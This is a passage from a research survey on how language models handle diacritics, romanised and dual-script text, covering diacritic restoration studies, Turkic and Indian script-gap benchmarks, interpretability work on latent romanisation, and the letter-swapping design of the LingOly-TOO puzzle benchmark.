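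Removing diacritics also makes some different words identical. Greek νόμος ("law") and νομός ("county") differ in writing only by the accent. The developers of GreekBERT, a language model for Greek, removed all accents from its training text. The model does poorly at analysing the grammatical forms of words, and Gorman and Pinter suspect that the missing accents are the cause.

In their translation examples, diacritics sometimes helped and sometimes caused errors. MarianNMT, a machine translation system, mistranslated a Russian verb meaning "fall" as "grow" when it had a stress mark, but translated it correctly without one. With a similar verb, it mistranslated the unmarked form instead. In a Spanish sentence about a woman, dropping the accent from *burlándose* ("mocking") made the Hebrew translation masculine. These are single examples from a preliminary survey, so they don't show how often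 such errors occur. In another case, BioMistral, a medical model, explained Romanian medical terms better without diacritics, which is how people often type them.

Inconsistent use of diacritics makes Romanian text hard for a model to learn from. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a Romanian language model, describes two opposite effects. When writers leave out diacritics, different words become identical. When only some sources include them, the same word appears in several forms, such as *mamă* ("mother") and *mama*. The model then has to learn from context which differences matter.

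Gorman and Pinter found that the first LLaMA model's tokeniser split a fully diacritised Arabic verse into 62 tokens, but only 28 after the diacritics were stripped. A Hebrew sentence fell from 98 tokens to 42, but a Spanish one only from 63 to 62. The Arabic ratio of 2.2 is the same as the one Inoue and colleagues found for Llama 3.1. Both studies advise against routinely stripping diacritics.

Studies differ on how much removing diacritics lowers scores. Gorman and Pinter expect a measurable drop, while Inoue and colleagues found a loss of only 0.4 points, even on questions that had diacritics to remove. Differences between the languages probably explain much of the disagreement. Arabic readers normally manage without the marks, and most of the Arabic that models learn from lacks them, whereas Greek and Spanish writers normally include their accents. The tasks also differ. A mistake about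 one word's gender or tense makes a grammatical analysis wrong, but it may not stop a model from choosing the right answer to a geography question.

### Vietnamese and Yoruba

Vietnamese is a better test of removing diacritics because they are part of its standard spelling. In *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?*, Ha, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested four models that classify a text by choosing from a list of labels. They used 13 tests, including sentiment analysis and hate speech detection, and measured macro-F1, a score out of 100 that counts rare categories as heavily as common ones. Removing diacritics lowered the average score by 9.51 to 15.47 points, depending on the model, far more than typing errors or the abbreviations common in online chat did.

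It also changed far more of the text. JEV, a model from 2026 that did best overall, scored 69.44 on the original text.

| Change to the text | Characters changed | JEV's score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat abbreviations | 2.14% | 68.34 | 1.10 |
| Typing errors | 4.93% | 66.37 | 3.07 |
| No diacritics | 18.28% | 59.93 | 9.51 |

JEV lost about half a point for every 1% of characters changed by removing diacritics, and slightly more for every 1% changed by typing errors. Removing diacritics therefore seems to lower Vietnamese scores so much because it changes so many characters, not because each diacritic is unusually important. The other three models have only about 300 million parameters each, so larger models may handle missing diacritics better.

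Removing diacritics can lower a model's score because it removes information and because it produces word forms that the model has rarely seen. An experiment on Yoruba, a tonal language of West Africa, comes close to separating these effects. *Natural language processing for African languages* compared systems for translating Yoruba into English, some trained with diacritics and some without, so the second group had seen unmarked words in training. When the training text included material similar to the test, both kinds of system scored 14.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Diacritics helped when the training text came only from religious sources and the test did not. With suitable training text, the systems could apparently recover most of the missing information from context. However, a BLEU score of 14.0 is low, and a better system might make more use of the diacritics.

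Diacritics can also change a score when the model's answers stay the same. *Sometin Beta Pass Notin* (2026), a study of speech recognition in Nigerian languages, scored transcripts with and without their diacritics. For one model, the share of Yoruba words counted as wrong was 110% higher with diacritics than without. Both scores are valid, because someone who wants only the gist may not need the diacritics, while a publisher does.

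### Restoring diacritics

Diacritisation, also called diacritic restoration, can itself serve as a test. A researcher can easily make one by stripping the diacritics from a correctly marked text and keeping the original as the answer key. The usual measure is the word error rate, roughly the percentage of words the model gets wrong.

A diacritic restoration score means little without the score for leaving the text as it is. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Diacritic Restoration in Romanian Texts* (2025) used an imaginary "Echo" model, which returns its input unchanged, as the baseline. Several real models did worse than Echo, which can happen when a model misplaces diacritics or changes words it should have copied.

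*Diacritic Restoration for Low-Resource Indigenous Languages* (Coto-Solano, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this baseline for two languages with very little text online. Bribri has about 7,000 speakers in Costa Rica and uses diacritics for tone, nasal vowels and vowel quality. Cook Islands Māori, a Polynesian language with about 12,500 speakers in the islands, marks long vowels and has a special character for the glottal stop, the catch in the throat in *uh-oh*. The researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model from 2025, with three smaller models they trained for the task. The table gives word error rates in per cent, so lower is better.

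| Method | Bribri | Cook Islands Māori |
|---|---|---|
| Text left unchanged | 85 | 33 |
| Claude, no examples | 85 | 30 |
| Claude, with examples | 40 | 11 |
| mT5, trained for the task | 43 | 24 |
| T5, trained for the task | 32 | 9 |
| ByT5, trained for the task | 16 | 7 |

Without examples, Claude did no better in Bribri than leaving the text unchanged would have. Giving it the equivalent of 150,000 tokens of correctly marked text as examples more than halved its error rate. Claude seems to have known almost nothing about Bribri spelling but could learn much of it from the prompt. Tone was hardest for every model trained for the task.

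ByT5, which reads text as bytes, made the fewest errors. It needed only about 10,000 words of training text (some 20 pages) to reduce the error rate to around 25%. Coto-Solano and colleagues attribute its success to reading bytes, because the model receives each mark as a separate piece or part of one. They had to extend the vocabularies of T5 and mT5 to cover Bribri's diacritics.

The Bribri answer key follows one spelling system, but the language has at least three, and writers have spelled *taî* ("much") in 14 different ways. Some spellings scored as errors might therefore be acceptable to a Bribri reader. Coto-Solano and colleagues stress that such variation is not a mistake by the writer.

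Studies of larger languages disagree about whether general models can match programs built to restore diacritics. *Are LLMs Good Text Diacritizers?* (Toyin, Magdy and Aldarmaki, 2026) compared 12 large language models with four specialised programs on MultiDiac, a new test set in Arabic and Yoruba. Many of the general models did better than the specialised programs in both languages. Smaller general models often invented text, but a little extra training reduced this problem for Yoruba.

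Gali and Muhammad (2026), in *Yo-ByT5*, found the reverse for Yoruba. The task is hard because *igba* without diacritics, for example, can be any of four words, meaning "calabash", "time", "garden egg" and "two hundred". They compared gpt-oss:120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, with their own version of ByT5, which has 300 million. gpt-oss:120b got the marks wrong on 28.42% of the letters that needed them, and ByT5 on 10.14%. But Gali and Muhammad tested only one general model, with one prompt and one run, on a different test set. Their result shows that size alone is not enough, but doesn't rule out other general models doing well.

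The OpenAI model also had trouble copying text accurately. It kept the underlying letters intact in 53.4% of sentences shorter than 60 characters, but in only 3.0% of those with 240 or more. A user who asked it to add diacritics to a long document would get back a text with some of the original letters changed.

The test set had an encoding fault of the kind Gorman and Pinter describe. Of the dots that Yoruba places under some letters, 3.56% used non-standard code points. Gali and Muhammad corrected them before scoring so that correct answers would match.

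### How difficult a diacritic system is

Some languages have more diacritics than others, and some use them less predictably. Cohen and Pinter (2026), in *The Degree of Language Diacriticity and Its Effect on Tasks*, propose ways to measure this. They call a letter together with its marks a rune, so a, á and ắ are three runes with the same base letter. One of their measures, rune surprisal, is

RS(*r*) = −log *P*(*r* | *c*)

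where *P*(*r* | *c*) is the share of all occurrences of the base letter *c* that take the form *r*. If a Spanish text has 90 plain a's and 10 á's, the surprisal is −ln 0.9 = 0.11 for a and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 for á. The average over the 100 letters is 0.33. A text in which both forms were equally common would average 0.69, because a reader could not guess which was coming.

Diacritic structural surprisal ignores how often each form occurs and looks only at which combinations exist:

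DSS(*r*) = −Σ log(*n*(*d*, *c*) / *n*(*c*))

Here *n*(*c*) is the number of different runes built on the letter *c*, *n*(*d*, *c*) is the number of those that contain the mark *d*, and the sum covers every mark in *r*. Vietnamese has three vowel forms built on a (a, ă and â), and each can have no tone mark or one of five, which makes 18 runes. The acute accent appears in three of them and the breve (˘) in six. The structural surprisal of ắ, which has both, is therefore −ln(3/18) − ln(6/18) = 2.89. For Spanish á it is −ln(1/2) = 0.69.

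Cohen and Pinter calculated these measures for 24 collections of text in 15 languages and trained a separate restoration model on each, using the older BERT design. Structural surprisal correlated at −0.98 with the percentage of words that the models restored correctly. The correlation was weaker, at −0.57, among the 11 languages that allow only one mark per letter. It was −0.92 among the four that allow several, but that figure comes from only six collections.

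The overall correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the measure of success does not account for the score a program would get by leaving the text unchanged. Only 8% of German words have a diacritic, so such a program would get 92% of German words right, but almost no Arabic words. In the table, the first three columns come from Cohen and Pinter, and the last two are calculated from those three. "Errors removed" is the share of errors in the unchanged text that the model eliminated.

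| Language | Words with marks (%) | Structural surprisal | Words correct, model (%) | Words correct, unchanged text (%) | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 8.0 | 0.009 | 94.9 | 92.0 | 36 |
| Spanish | 11.3 | 0.018 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 47 |
| Turkish | 31.0 | 0.057 | 96.3 | 69.0 | 88 |
| Czech | 55.1 | 0.121 | 87.4 | 44.9 | 77 |
| Vietnamese | 83.1 | 0.513 | 74.2 | 16.9 | 69 |
| Hebrew | 99.8 | 1.487 | 54.5 | 0.2 | 54 |
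| Arabic | 99.6 | 1.784 | 35.6 | 0.4 | 35 |

By this standard, the model did about as well in German as in Arabic, and much better in Turkish than in either. Complexity still seems to matter, since success falls steadily from Turkish to Arabic. But much of the gap in raw accuracy between German and Arabic comes from the difference in how many words need marks.

### Restoring marks and understanding marked text

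A model that restores diacritics badly may still understand text with or without them. Similarly, *ReNikud* (2026), a study of Hebrew pronunciation, notes that most Hebrew speakers read unmarked Hebrew every day but lack the specialist knowledge to add vowel marks correctly.

Restoring diacritics also depends on knowing how words sound. *ReNikud* took a model that had learned Hebrew pronunciation from recordings and trained it to add vowel marks. With 1,000 example sentences, its word error rate was 23.6%, against 37.4% for a comparable model that had not learned from recordings. With 10,000 examples, the rates were 13.4% and 15.7%. The test had only 100 sentences, but the difference with 1,000 examples was large. A model may need to know much less about pronunciation to answer a question about history.

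GPT-4o similarly reads Arabic diacritics well but is unreliable at writing them. It lost only 1.4 points when Inoue and colleagues gave it fully diacritised examination questions. In *Proper Noun Diacritization for Arabic Wikipedia*, it added the right marks to only 73% of names, even though it also received each name in English. Names are especially hard to diacritise because many are foreign and context gives little information about their vowels, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

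A model may also be able to restore diacritics in a language it cannot otherwise use. ByT5 learned to restore 84% of Bribri words correctly from a collection of fewer than 80,000 words, but that training did not teach it to answer questions in Bribri. It could restore many words by learning which marks usually go with which neighbouring letters. If a benchmark averages restoration with reading comprehension, a specialised program could gain points for a language it cannot use. A model that reads Hebrew well could lose points on the same benchmark because it cannot restore diacritics, a skill most Hebrew speakers also lack.

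## Experiments that present the same questions in two scripts

Changing a word's script replaces all of its letters, not just the few with diacritics. A dual-script test asks the same questions in two scripts, such as Kazakh in Cyrillic and Latin letters. The language, content and difficulty stay the same, so a difference in scores must come from the script and how well the model has learned to process it.

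Comparisons between languages rarely use the same questions. *TUMLU* (Isbarov, Akhundjanova and colleagues, 2025) contains 38,139 school-level questions in eight Turkic languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored 96% on the Kazakh mathematics questions and 70% on the Uzbek ones. But the Kazakh questions cover only middle-school topics, while the Uzbek ones imitate university entrance examinations, so the gap is not evidence that the model is better at Kazakh.

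The control works only if converting the script loses no information. Serbian's Cyrillic and Latin alphabets match almost letter for letter, and people use both every day. Other conversions merge sounds that the original script keeps apart, which makes the question harder to read. The two versions also differ in more than script. The tokeniser splits them differently, one may have less standardised spelling, and the model has often learned from much more text in one script than in the other.

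### School questions in Turkic languages

Most TUMLU questions come from real or sample university entrance examinations, and nearly all have four options. Isbarov and colleagues tested 12 models on a smaller set, with up to 100 questions in each of seven subjects. They also automatically converted the questions in four of the languages into a second script. The table gives three models' percentage scores and the number of words in each script in FineWeb 2, a large public collection of web text.

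| Language | Script | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 2 27B | Words in FineWeb 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimean Tatar | Latin | 80.0 | 61.8 | 49.8 | 21.4 million |
| Crimean Tatar | Cyrillic | 66.1 | 47.6 | 43.5 | 1.9 million |
| Kazakh | Cyrillic | 82.7 | 64.3 | 58.5 | 1.8 billion |
| Kazakh | Latin | 78.0 | 54.1 | 46.3 | 0 |
| Uyghur | Arabic | 70.8 | 56.1 | 42.2 | not listed |
| Uyghur | Latin | 64.5 | 53.4 | 36.0 | not listed |
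| Uzbek | Latin | 68.6 | 50.4 | 36.9 | 617 million |
| Uzbek | Cyrillic | 67.9 | 51.1 | 39.4 | 492 million |

Isbarov and colleagues attribute the gaps to the amount of text in each script. All three models did better in Latin for Crimean Tatar and in Cyrillic for Kazakh, the scripts with more text. They also did better on Uyghur in Arabic script, which is how nearly all Uyghur is written. Uzbek has similar amounts of text in both scripts, and its gaps are small and don't consistently favor either one. With at most 700 questions per language, gaps of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

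This explanation predicts which script will score higher, but not by how much. Claude lost only 4.7 points on Kazakh in Latin script, which is absent from FineWeb 2, but 13.9 points on Crimean Tatar in Cyrillic, which has 1.9 million words in that dataset. Text in related languages may account for the difference. Crimean Tatar in Latin script looks much like Turkish, which has a great deal of text, and a model can also use what it learned from Turkish to read Kazakh in Latin script. Isbarov and colleagues similarly attribute the good Crimean Tatar scores to the language's closeness to better-represented ones.

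Some of the other models were exceptions. GPT-4o did about equally well on Uyghur in both scripts. Llama 3.1 70B scored 28.5% in Arabic script, barely above chance, and 41.3% in Latin script, although Uyghur speakers rarely use the latter. The model may have recognised words from Turkish or Uzbek when they were written in familiar letters.

A model that scores 80% on multiple-choice questions in Crimean Tatar may still be unable to write a usable paragraph in the language. Isbarov and colleagues ran the models' Crimean Tatar answers through Google's language detector, which classified only a small portion of the text as Crimean Tatar. Almost all the answers mixed Crimean Tatar with Turkish. When the questions were in Kazakh in Latin letters, the detector often classified the answers as Tatar, though it had easily recognised the Cyrillic ones as Kazakh. Some of these errors may come from the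 detector itself, which, like the models, was probably trained on little Latin-script Kazakh.

### Health messages in native and Latin letters

In India, people often type in the less-studied script. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites a 2014 analysis of social media in which 93% of posts by native Hindi speakers were in Latin letters and 3% in Devanagari.

*Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,153 WhatsApp messages about pregnancy and newborns, sent to an Indian health charity. The messages were in English, Nepali and five Indian languages, and more than 80% of the Hindi ones were in Latin letters. Each model labeled each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to judge. The researchers compared these labels with human ones using weighted F1, a score out of 100 that gives common labels more weight than rare ones.

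All eight models did worst on romanised messages. The five strongest each lost between 1 and 8 points on average compared with native script. Sarvam-M, which its developers optimised for Indian languages, lost nearly 7. Losses were generally largest in Nepali, where they reached 24 points. The table gives the results for two of the strongest models.

| Language | GPT-4o, native | GPT-4o, romanised | Qwen3-80B, native | Qwen3-80B, romanised |
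|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 82.6 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 77.8 |
| Kannada | 77.8 | 75.0 | 81.8 | 59.5 |
| Marathi | 68.6 | 64.9 | 67.4 | 55.9 |
| Nepali | 80.7 | 71.8 | 80.1 | 68.3 |
| Punjabi | 86.5 | 78.3 | 85.0 | 73.5 |
| Telugu | 81.5 | 73.1 | 77.6 | 66.6 |
| All messages | 78.5 | 75.9 | 78.2 | 70.5 |

The bottom row understates the effect because the two groups of messages contain different mixes of languages. GPT-4o's overall gap is 2.6 points, which is smaller than its gap in any single language. Hindi, which GPT-4o handles well, makes up 40% of the romanised messages but only 15% of the native-script ones. Marathi, its weakest language, makes up 9% of the romanised messages and 24% of the native-script ones. When the six languages are weighted equally, the average gap is 5.8 points for GPT-4o and about 12 for Qwen3.

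Different people wrote the native-script and Latin-letter messages, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of script. Users who type in Latin letters might also write more vaguely or ask about different problems. Khullar and colleagues ran a control with 453 questions from HealthBench, a mostly English medical benchmark, which physicians had sorted by urgency. GPT-4o translated each question into all six languages, in both native script and Latin letters. Five models still scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the romanised versions, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 3 points.

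Khullar and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from how the text is written rather than from its content. The control supports this only if GPT-4o translated equally well into both forms. If it made more mistakes in romanised Kannada, for example, those mistakes would look like an effect of script.

Another check avoids this problem by starting from the real messages. GPT-4o rewrote the romanised messages in native script, and the models then classified them again. GPT-4o's score rose from 75.9 to 80.1 and Qwen3's from 70.5 to 78.0, close to their scores on messages that users had typed in native script. The content of the romanised messages therefore does not seem to have been harder to classify. But the rewriting probably also tidied up the spelling, so script alone may not account for the whole gain.

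The lower scores came mainly from models labelling non-emergencies as too vague to judge. Averaged over four of the strongest models, this happened to 12.8% of non-emergencies in native script and 25.2% of those in Latin script. The most dangerous mistake, labelling an emergency as a non-emergency, was less common in Latin script (15.3%) than in native script (21.2%). Khullar and colleagues estimate that the script gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors among the 41 million people the charity has reached. Judging by these figures, many of those errors would be routine questions treated as unclear rather than missed emergencies.

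Khullar and colleagues also asked whether the models had misunderstood the romanised messages. They had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning that Qwen3-32B wrote before giving each label. In the HealthBench test, Qwen3-32B had understood the message in 92% of its wrong answers on romanised Hindi, but in only 31% of those on romanised Telugu. On questions it had understood in both scripts, it still scored about 4 points lower with romanised text. The gap was 11.2 points in Kannada, but in Punjabi the model scored slightly higher with romanised text. A message counted as understood if the reasoning captured the main clinical point, so the model might still have missed a detail that affected the urgency.

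### Why romanisation sometimes helps

In other experiments, romanisation raised scores. In *RomanSetu*, Husain, Dabre and colleagues (2024) continued training Llama 2, a mostly English model, on about 500 million words in each of five Indian languages. They trained one version on native script and another on the same text in Latin letters. After both were trained to follow instructions, the romanised version matched or beat the native-script one on a range of tasks, including translation. *CyrillicQA* (2026), which tests Western languages in Cyrillic letters, cites a 2024 study by Ma and colleagues in which models did up to 25% better on prompts converted to Latin script.

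More recent results on Bangla suggest the opposite. *5-Dialects-BN* (Jawad, Jim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on sentences in five Bangla dialects and the standard language. Without worked examples, Gemini 3 Flash scored 46.4 on BLEU when translating into English from Bangla script, and 40.1 from Latin letters. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 38.0 to 24.6. The losses were much smaller when the models only had to judge whether a sentence was subjective or objective, perhaps because this does not require understanding every word. Gemini's F1 score fell from 69.6 to 67.0 and Claude's from 66.2 to 64.0.

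Jawad and colleagues blame heavier token splitting and the loss of some distinctions, such as vowel length, in the romanisation they used. Differences in training text and inconsistent spelling could also explain why romanisation helps in some studies and hurts in others.

Shorter token sequences probably helped in RomanSetu. Llama 2's tokeniser split an average Hindi word into 7.36 tokens in Devanagari but only 2.98 in Latin letters. For Gujarati, the figures were 18.44 and 3.39. But the number of tokens does not explain why GPT-4o did worse on the romanised health messages. Arimbur and colleagues found that its tokeniser uses about as many tokens for native text as for romanised text in most South Asian languages. The Kazakh results also suggest that the number of tokens is not the main cause, because all three models did better in Cyrillic even though Latin letters take fewer bytes.

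The information lost in romanisation seems to matter little if a model learns from romanised text from the start. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) trained encoders, models that analyse text but do not write it, on either native or romanised text. Across six languages and five tasks, the romanised models scored on average 1.3% lower with one conversion program and 0.5% lower with another. The gap stayed small even with a vocabulary of only 10,000 tokens, where romanisation made many more words look alike. The result applies to scripts whose signs stand for sounds, and romanising Chinese would lose much more information.

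Training text therefore looks like the main factor. The models that did well on romanised text in these two studies had learned from large amounts of it. Jawad and colleagues also trained models on romanised Bangla, but with only 160 examples per dialect, and native script still gave better results. Lack of exposure can lower scores even when the spelling is consistent, as in TUMLU's Kazakh questions, which were all converted by one program.

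Inconsistent spelling probably makes the problem worse, because when people spell a word in several ways, each spelling appears less often in the training text. In one message in Script Gap, the writer asks in romanised Hindi what to do in the eighth month of pregnancy: "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye". The writer shortens *karna* ("do") to *krna* and *nahi* ("not") to *ni*. GPT-4o described the message as a general inquiry but labelled it too vague to judge. Husain and colleagues avoided much of this variation by using one program to romanise both the training text and the tests. A researcher could measure the effect of spelling by asking Hindi speakers to type the same messages freely in Latin letters, then comparing a model's scores on their versions with its scores on a program's consistent romanisation.

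Some studies measure perplexity instead of accuracy, which can greatly exaggerate the gap between scripts. *Script Sensitivity* (2026) reports that perplexity was 312 times as high for romanised Sinhala as for Sinhala script, taking the median across models. As *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) points out, that study measured perplexity per token across different tokenisers. If romanised Sinhala takes fewer tokens than the same text in Sinhala script, its perplexity per token will be higher even when the model predicts both versions equally well. Romanised Sinhala may well be much harder for these models, but the 312-fold ratio is not a reliable measure of the difference.

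### Signs of romanisation inside the models

A model may score lower in one script because it interprets the question incorrectly or because it makes an error later. Researchers have examined models' internal activity to distinguish between these causes. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token. After the last layer, the model converts these numbers into probabilities for the next token. A technique called the logit lens applies this final conversion to earlier layers to estimate which token the model would predict if it stopped there.

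Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *RomanLens*, used the logit lens on models translating single words. When Llama 2 translated the French word for "door" into Hindi, pieces of the Latin spelling *darwaza* appeared in layers 20 to 29, before the model produced the word in Devanagari. Saji and colleagues call this latent romanisation. They found it in Georgian and five Indian languages but not in Chinese. In most languages, romanised tokens appeared in a given late layer in at most 1% of cases when the model was writing the first token of a word, and in up to 20% when it was writing the last.

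They also used activation patching to test whether the model represents a word the same way in both scripts. For example, one prompt asks for the Italian translation of the Hindi word for "elephant", and another asks for the Italian translation of the Malayalam word for "sun". They copy the model's internal values (activations) for "elephant" into its processing of the second prompt and check whether it now answers "elephant" in Italian. The results were almost identical whether the Hindi word was in Devanagari or Latin letters.

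Saji and colleagues conclude that the models understand romanised and native text about equally well. Their test supports this for single, simple words whose translations they had checked by hand. It does not show that a model would understand a long romanised message with irregular spelling as well as the same message in native script, and the Telugu results in Script Gap suggest that it often would not.

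### How a model chooses its output script

*The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to transliteration. When models converted Malayalam words into Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic or Greek letters, Latin spellings again appeared in the late layers, more often than Saji and colleagues had found in translation. The logit lens shows that Latin spellings can be read from those layers but not whether the model needs them to reach its answer, so Gurgurov and colleagues also changed the model's internal numbers to see whether the output changed.

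For each layer, they averaged the model's internal numbers over 900 sentences in Latin letters (*L*) and over the same sentences in native script (*N*). The difference gives a direction from native script to Latin:

*v* = (*L* − *N*) / ‖*L* − *N*‖

The division makes *v* a vector of length 1. Adding a multiple of *v* at every layer made the model answer in Latin letters, and subtracting it made the model answer in native script, usually with much the same meaning. A direction calculated from Hindi and Arabic also turned Russian, Greek and Thai output into Latin letters. Steering away from Latin letters gave less consistent results, with Polish sometimes switching to Cyrillic and Indonesian to Thai script.

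Gurgurov and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that control this choice, focusing on attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, they found five that together could switch the script. They gave the model 70 prompts in romanised Hindi and replaced the outputs of these heads with their outputs for the same prompts in Devanagari. When they did this for every token, the model answered in Devanagari every time. Replacing only the top three heads, or five random ones, had no effect. Heads found with Hindi or Arabic also switched the script in most of the five other languages tested.

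Switching from native script to Latin was harder. The same intervention succeeded in 77% of cases, and no small group of heads was clearly responsible. But when the researchers turned off the ten most important heads, 20% of the answers to native-script prompts came out in Latin letters, while answers to romanised prompts never changed script. They conclude that Latin is the models' default script and that non-Latin output depends on a small set of components. The evidence comes mainly from models in two families and from languages with well-established romanised forms.

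A model that writes in Latin script by default will not necessarily answer romanised questions better. The experiments with attention heads concern the script a model writes in, whereas a multiple-choice test depends mostly on reading. For example, a model can easily write *darwaza* and still misread a user's abbreviated spelling of it.

### Whether the two scripts share representations

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found that native and romanised text share few language-specific units. They selected units (single neurons or combinations of them) whose activity was concentrated in a few languages, as measured by low entropy across languages. The overlap between the units selected for native text and those selected for the same text in Latin letters (units in both sets divided by units in either) was typically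 below 0.3. Romanised text also shared almost no units with English. Shuffling the words in each sentence, by contrast, left much of the set unchanged.

Verma and colleagues next replaced the activity of selected neurons with its average in another language. In Llama 3.2 1B, doing this to English neurons identified only with native-script text raised perplexity by 50%. Doing it to the equivalent Hindi neurons cut perplexity by 69%, but only because the model often switched to English, which it predicts more easily. Replacing the activity of neurons that responded to both scripts changed perplexity by only about 5% in either language. Verma and colleagues generally argue that units unaffected by changes in surface form matter most for generating text. This experiment suggests the opposite for changes of script, and they acknowledge in their appendix that the script-specific neurons had the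 larger effect.

They also argue that a lack of romanised training text does not fully explain the low overlap, because larger models can translate such text. Their translation scores only partly support this argument. The table gives the scores for translation into English. The metric, BERTScore, measures how similar a translation is in meaning to a reference translation.

| Language | Llama 3 8B, native | Llama 3 8B, romanised | Gemma 2 9B, native | Gemma 2 9B, romanised |
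|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

The models read romanised Russian well, so lack of exposure is a weak explanation for the Russian results. But they lose much of the meaning in romanised Hindi and most of it in romanised Urdu and Japanese, where too little romanised training text remains a likely cause of both the low scores and the low overlap.

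Serbian is a fairer test because people regularly use both of its scripts. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into simpler features, to five Gemma models. The same sentence in Cyrillic and Latin had an average feature overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. The overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. This study used only 30 sets of sentences, but a follow-up with 300, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), found an overlap of 0.73 in the largest model. Switching a Serbian sentence to the other script changed fewer features than rewording an English sentence. The overlap had almost no correlation with the difference in token counts.

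Karne attributes the conflict with Verma and colleagues to their use of text romanised by a program. Models rarely see such text, so the experiment changed both the script and how natural the text looked. The methods also differ. Verma and colleagues selected units that respond to few languages, which leaves out many features that represent meaning across languages, while Karne counted every feature active at the end of a sentence. A model could therefore use mostly the same features for meaning in both scripts but separate units for recognising and writing each script. Applying Verma and colleagues' method to Serbian would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of text.

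Even in Serbian, the match between scripts is incomplete. In the follow-up, Karne selected features that an automatic system had labelled as representing a topic or meaning, and that responded to a sentence in both English and Russian. These features failed to respond to the Serbian version up to four times as often as to a reworded English version. They also failed to respond to the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as to the Latin one, although both contained the same words. Such failures could lower a model's benchmark score, but Karne did not test question answering. Running the same analysis on TUMLU's Kazakh questions would show whether the model gets more answers wrong when fewer features respond in both scripts.

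## Experiments with disguised or invented writing

Changing a text's script usually leaves its language recognisable. Researchers can also rewrite a text so that a model should not recognise its language, or invent a language that no model has seen. The model then has to rely on the information in the prompt instead of what it learned about the language in training.

Many of these experiments use puzzles from the Linguistics Olympiads, competitions for school students. Contestants typically work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from example sentences and their translations, then apply those rules to translate new sentences. The puzzle contains everything they need, so it can test reasoning, but a model that already knows the language may score well without working out the rules. In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the questions from a set of puzzles without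 the examples. It still translated "A doctor went to Wales" correctly as *Aeth meddyg i Gymru*, because it had learned Welsh in training. Khouja and colleagues call this knowledge, as distinct from memorisation, where a model has already seen the puzzle and its answers.

### How LingOly-TOO disguises a language

LingOly-TOO builds on LingOly, a 2024 benchmark of puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. LingOly has 90 puzzles covering 94 languages, according to *UNVEILING* (Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2025). Khouja and colleagues took 82 problems at five levels of difficulty. They replaced each language's name with "Language X" and removed other clues to its identity, such as where its speakers live. They then respelled each language by swapping its letters, a method called orthographic obfuscation.

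Exchanging letters at random can make a puzzle unsolvable. One problem concerns a Turkish suffix meaning "without", whose vowel depends on the last vowel of the word:

| Last vowel | Suffix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| e or i | -siz | *ev* "house", *evsiz* "homeless" |
| o or u | -suz | *son* "end", *sonsuz* "endless" |
| ö or ü | -süz | *süt* "milk", *sütsüz* "without milk" |
| a or ı | -sız | *para* "money", *parasız* "penniless" |

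The two vowels in each pair share a lip shape and a tongue position, which helps solvers see the pattern. If only e and o were swapped, *evsiz* would become *ovsiz* and *sonsuz* would become *sensuz*. The suffix -siz would then follow o and i, and -suz would follow e and u, groupings that have no basis in sound. A solver who had seen examples with only some of the vowels could not work out the rest.

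A valid disguise of Turkish replaces vowels in pairs, so that the suffix vowel still harmonizes with the vowel before it. For example, if e and i become o and u, and o and u become a and ı, then *evsiz* becomes *ovsuz* and *sonsuz* becomes *sansız*.

Specialists in Olympiad puzzles wrote separate rules for each problem. They treated letter combinations that stand for one sound, such as English *sh*, as single units and decided which units could change places. For example, p, t and k have the voiced counterparts b, d and g. If the puzzle depends on these pairs, the pairs must move together, which allows 3! = 6 arrangements. If it depends only on which consonants are voiced, each group of three can be rearranged separately, which allows 3! × 3! = 36. The rules leave people's names unchanged, and any borrowed words that might help a solver, such as Nepali *pēnsil*.

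Khouja and colleagues randomly chose up to six valid disguises for each problem. This raised the number of question parts from 1,005 to 6,995, including the originals. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and found that the same steps solved every problem.

Scoring uses exact match, because partial credit would often reward copying from the puzzle. One question asks how to say "your iguana" to several people in Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua. The puzzle gives *kahma* for "iguana", and the answer is *kahmanama*. Claude Opus 4.1 answered *kahmana*, which shares most of its letters with the right answer but has the wrong possessive form in the wrong place.

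### Original, obfuscated and worst-case scores

The benchmark has three scores. Take a question with *m* parts, and let *c*₀ be the number that a model gets right in the original spelling and *c*₁ to *c*₆ the numbers it gets right in the six disguised versions. For that question:

original score = *c*₀ / *m*

obfuscated score = (*c*₁ + … + *c*₆) / 6*m*

worst-case score = the lowest *c* / *m*

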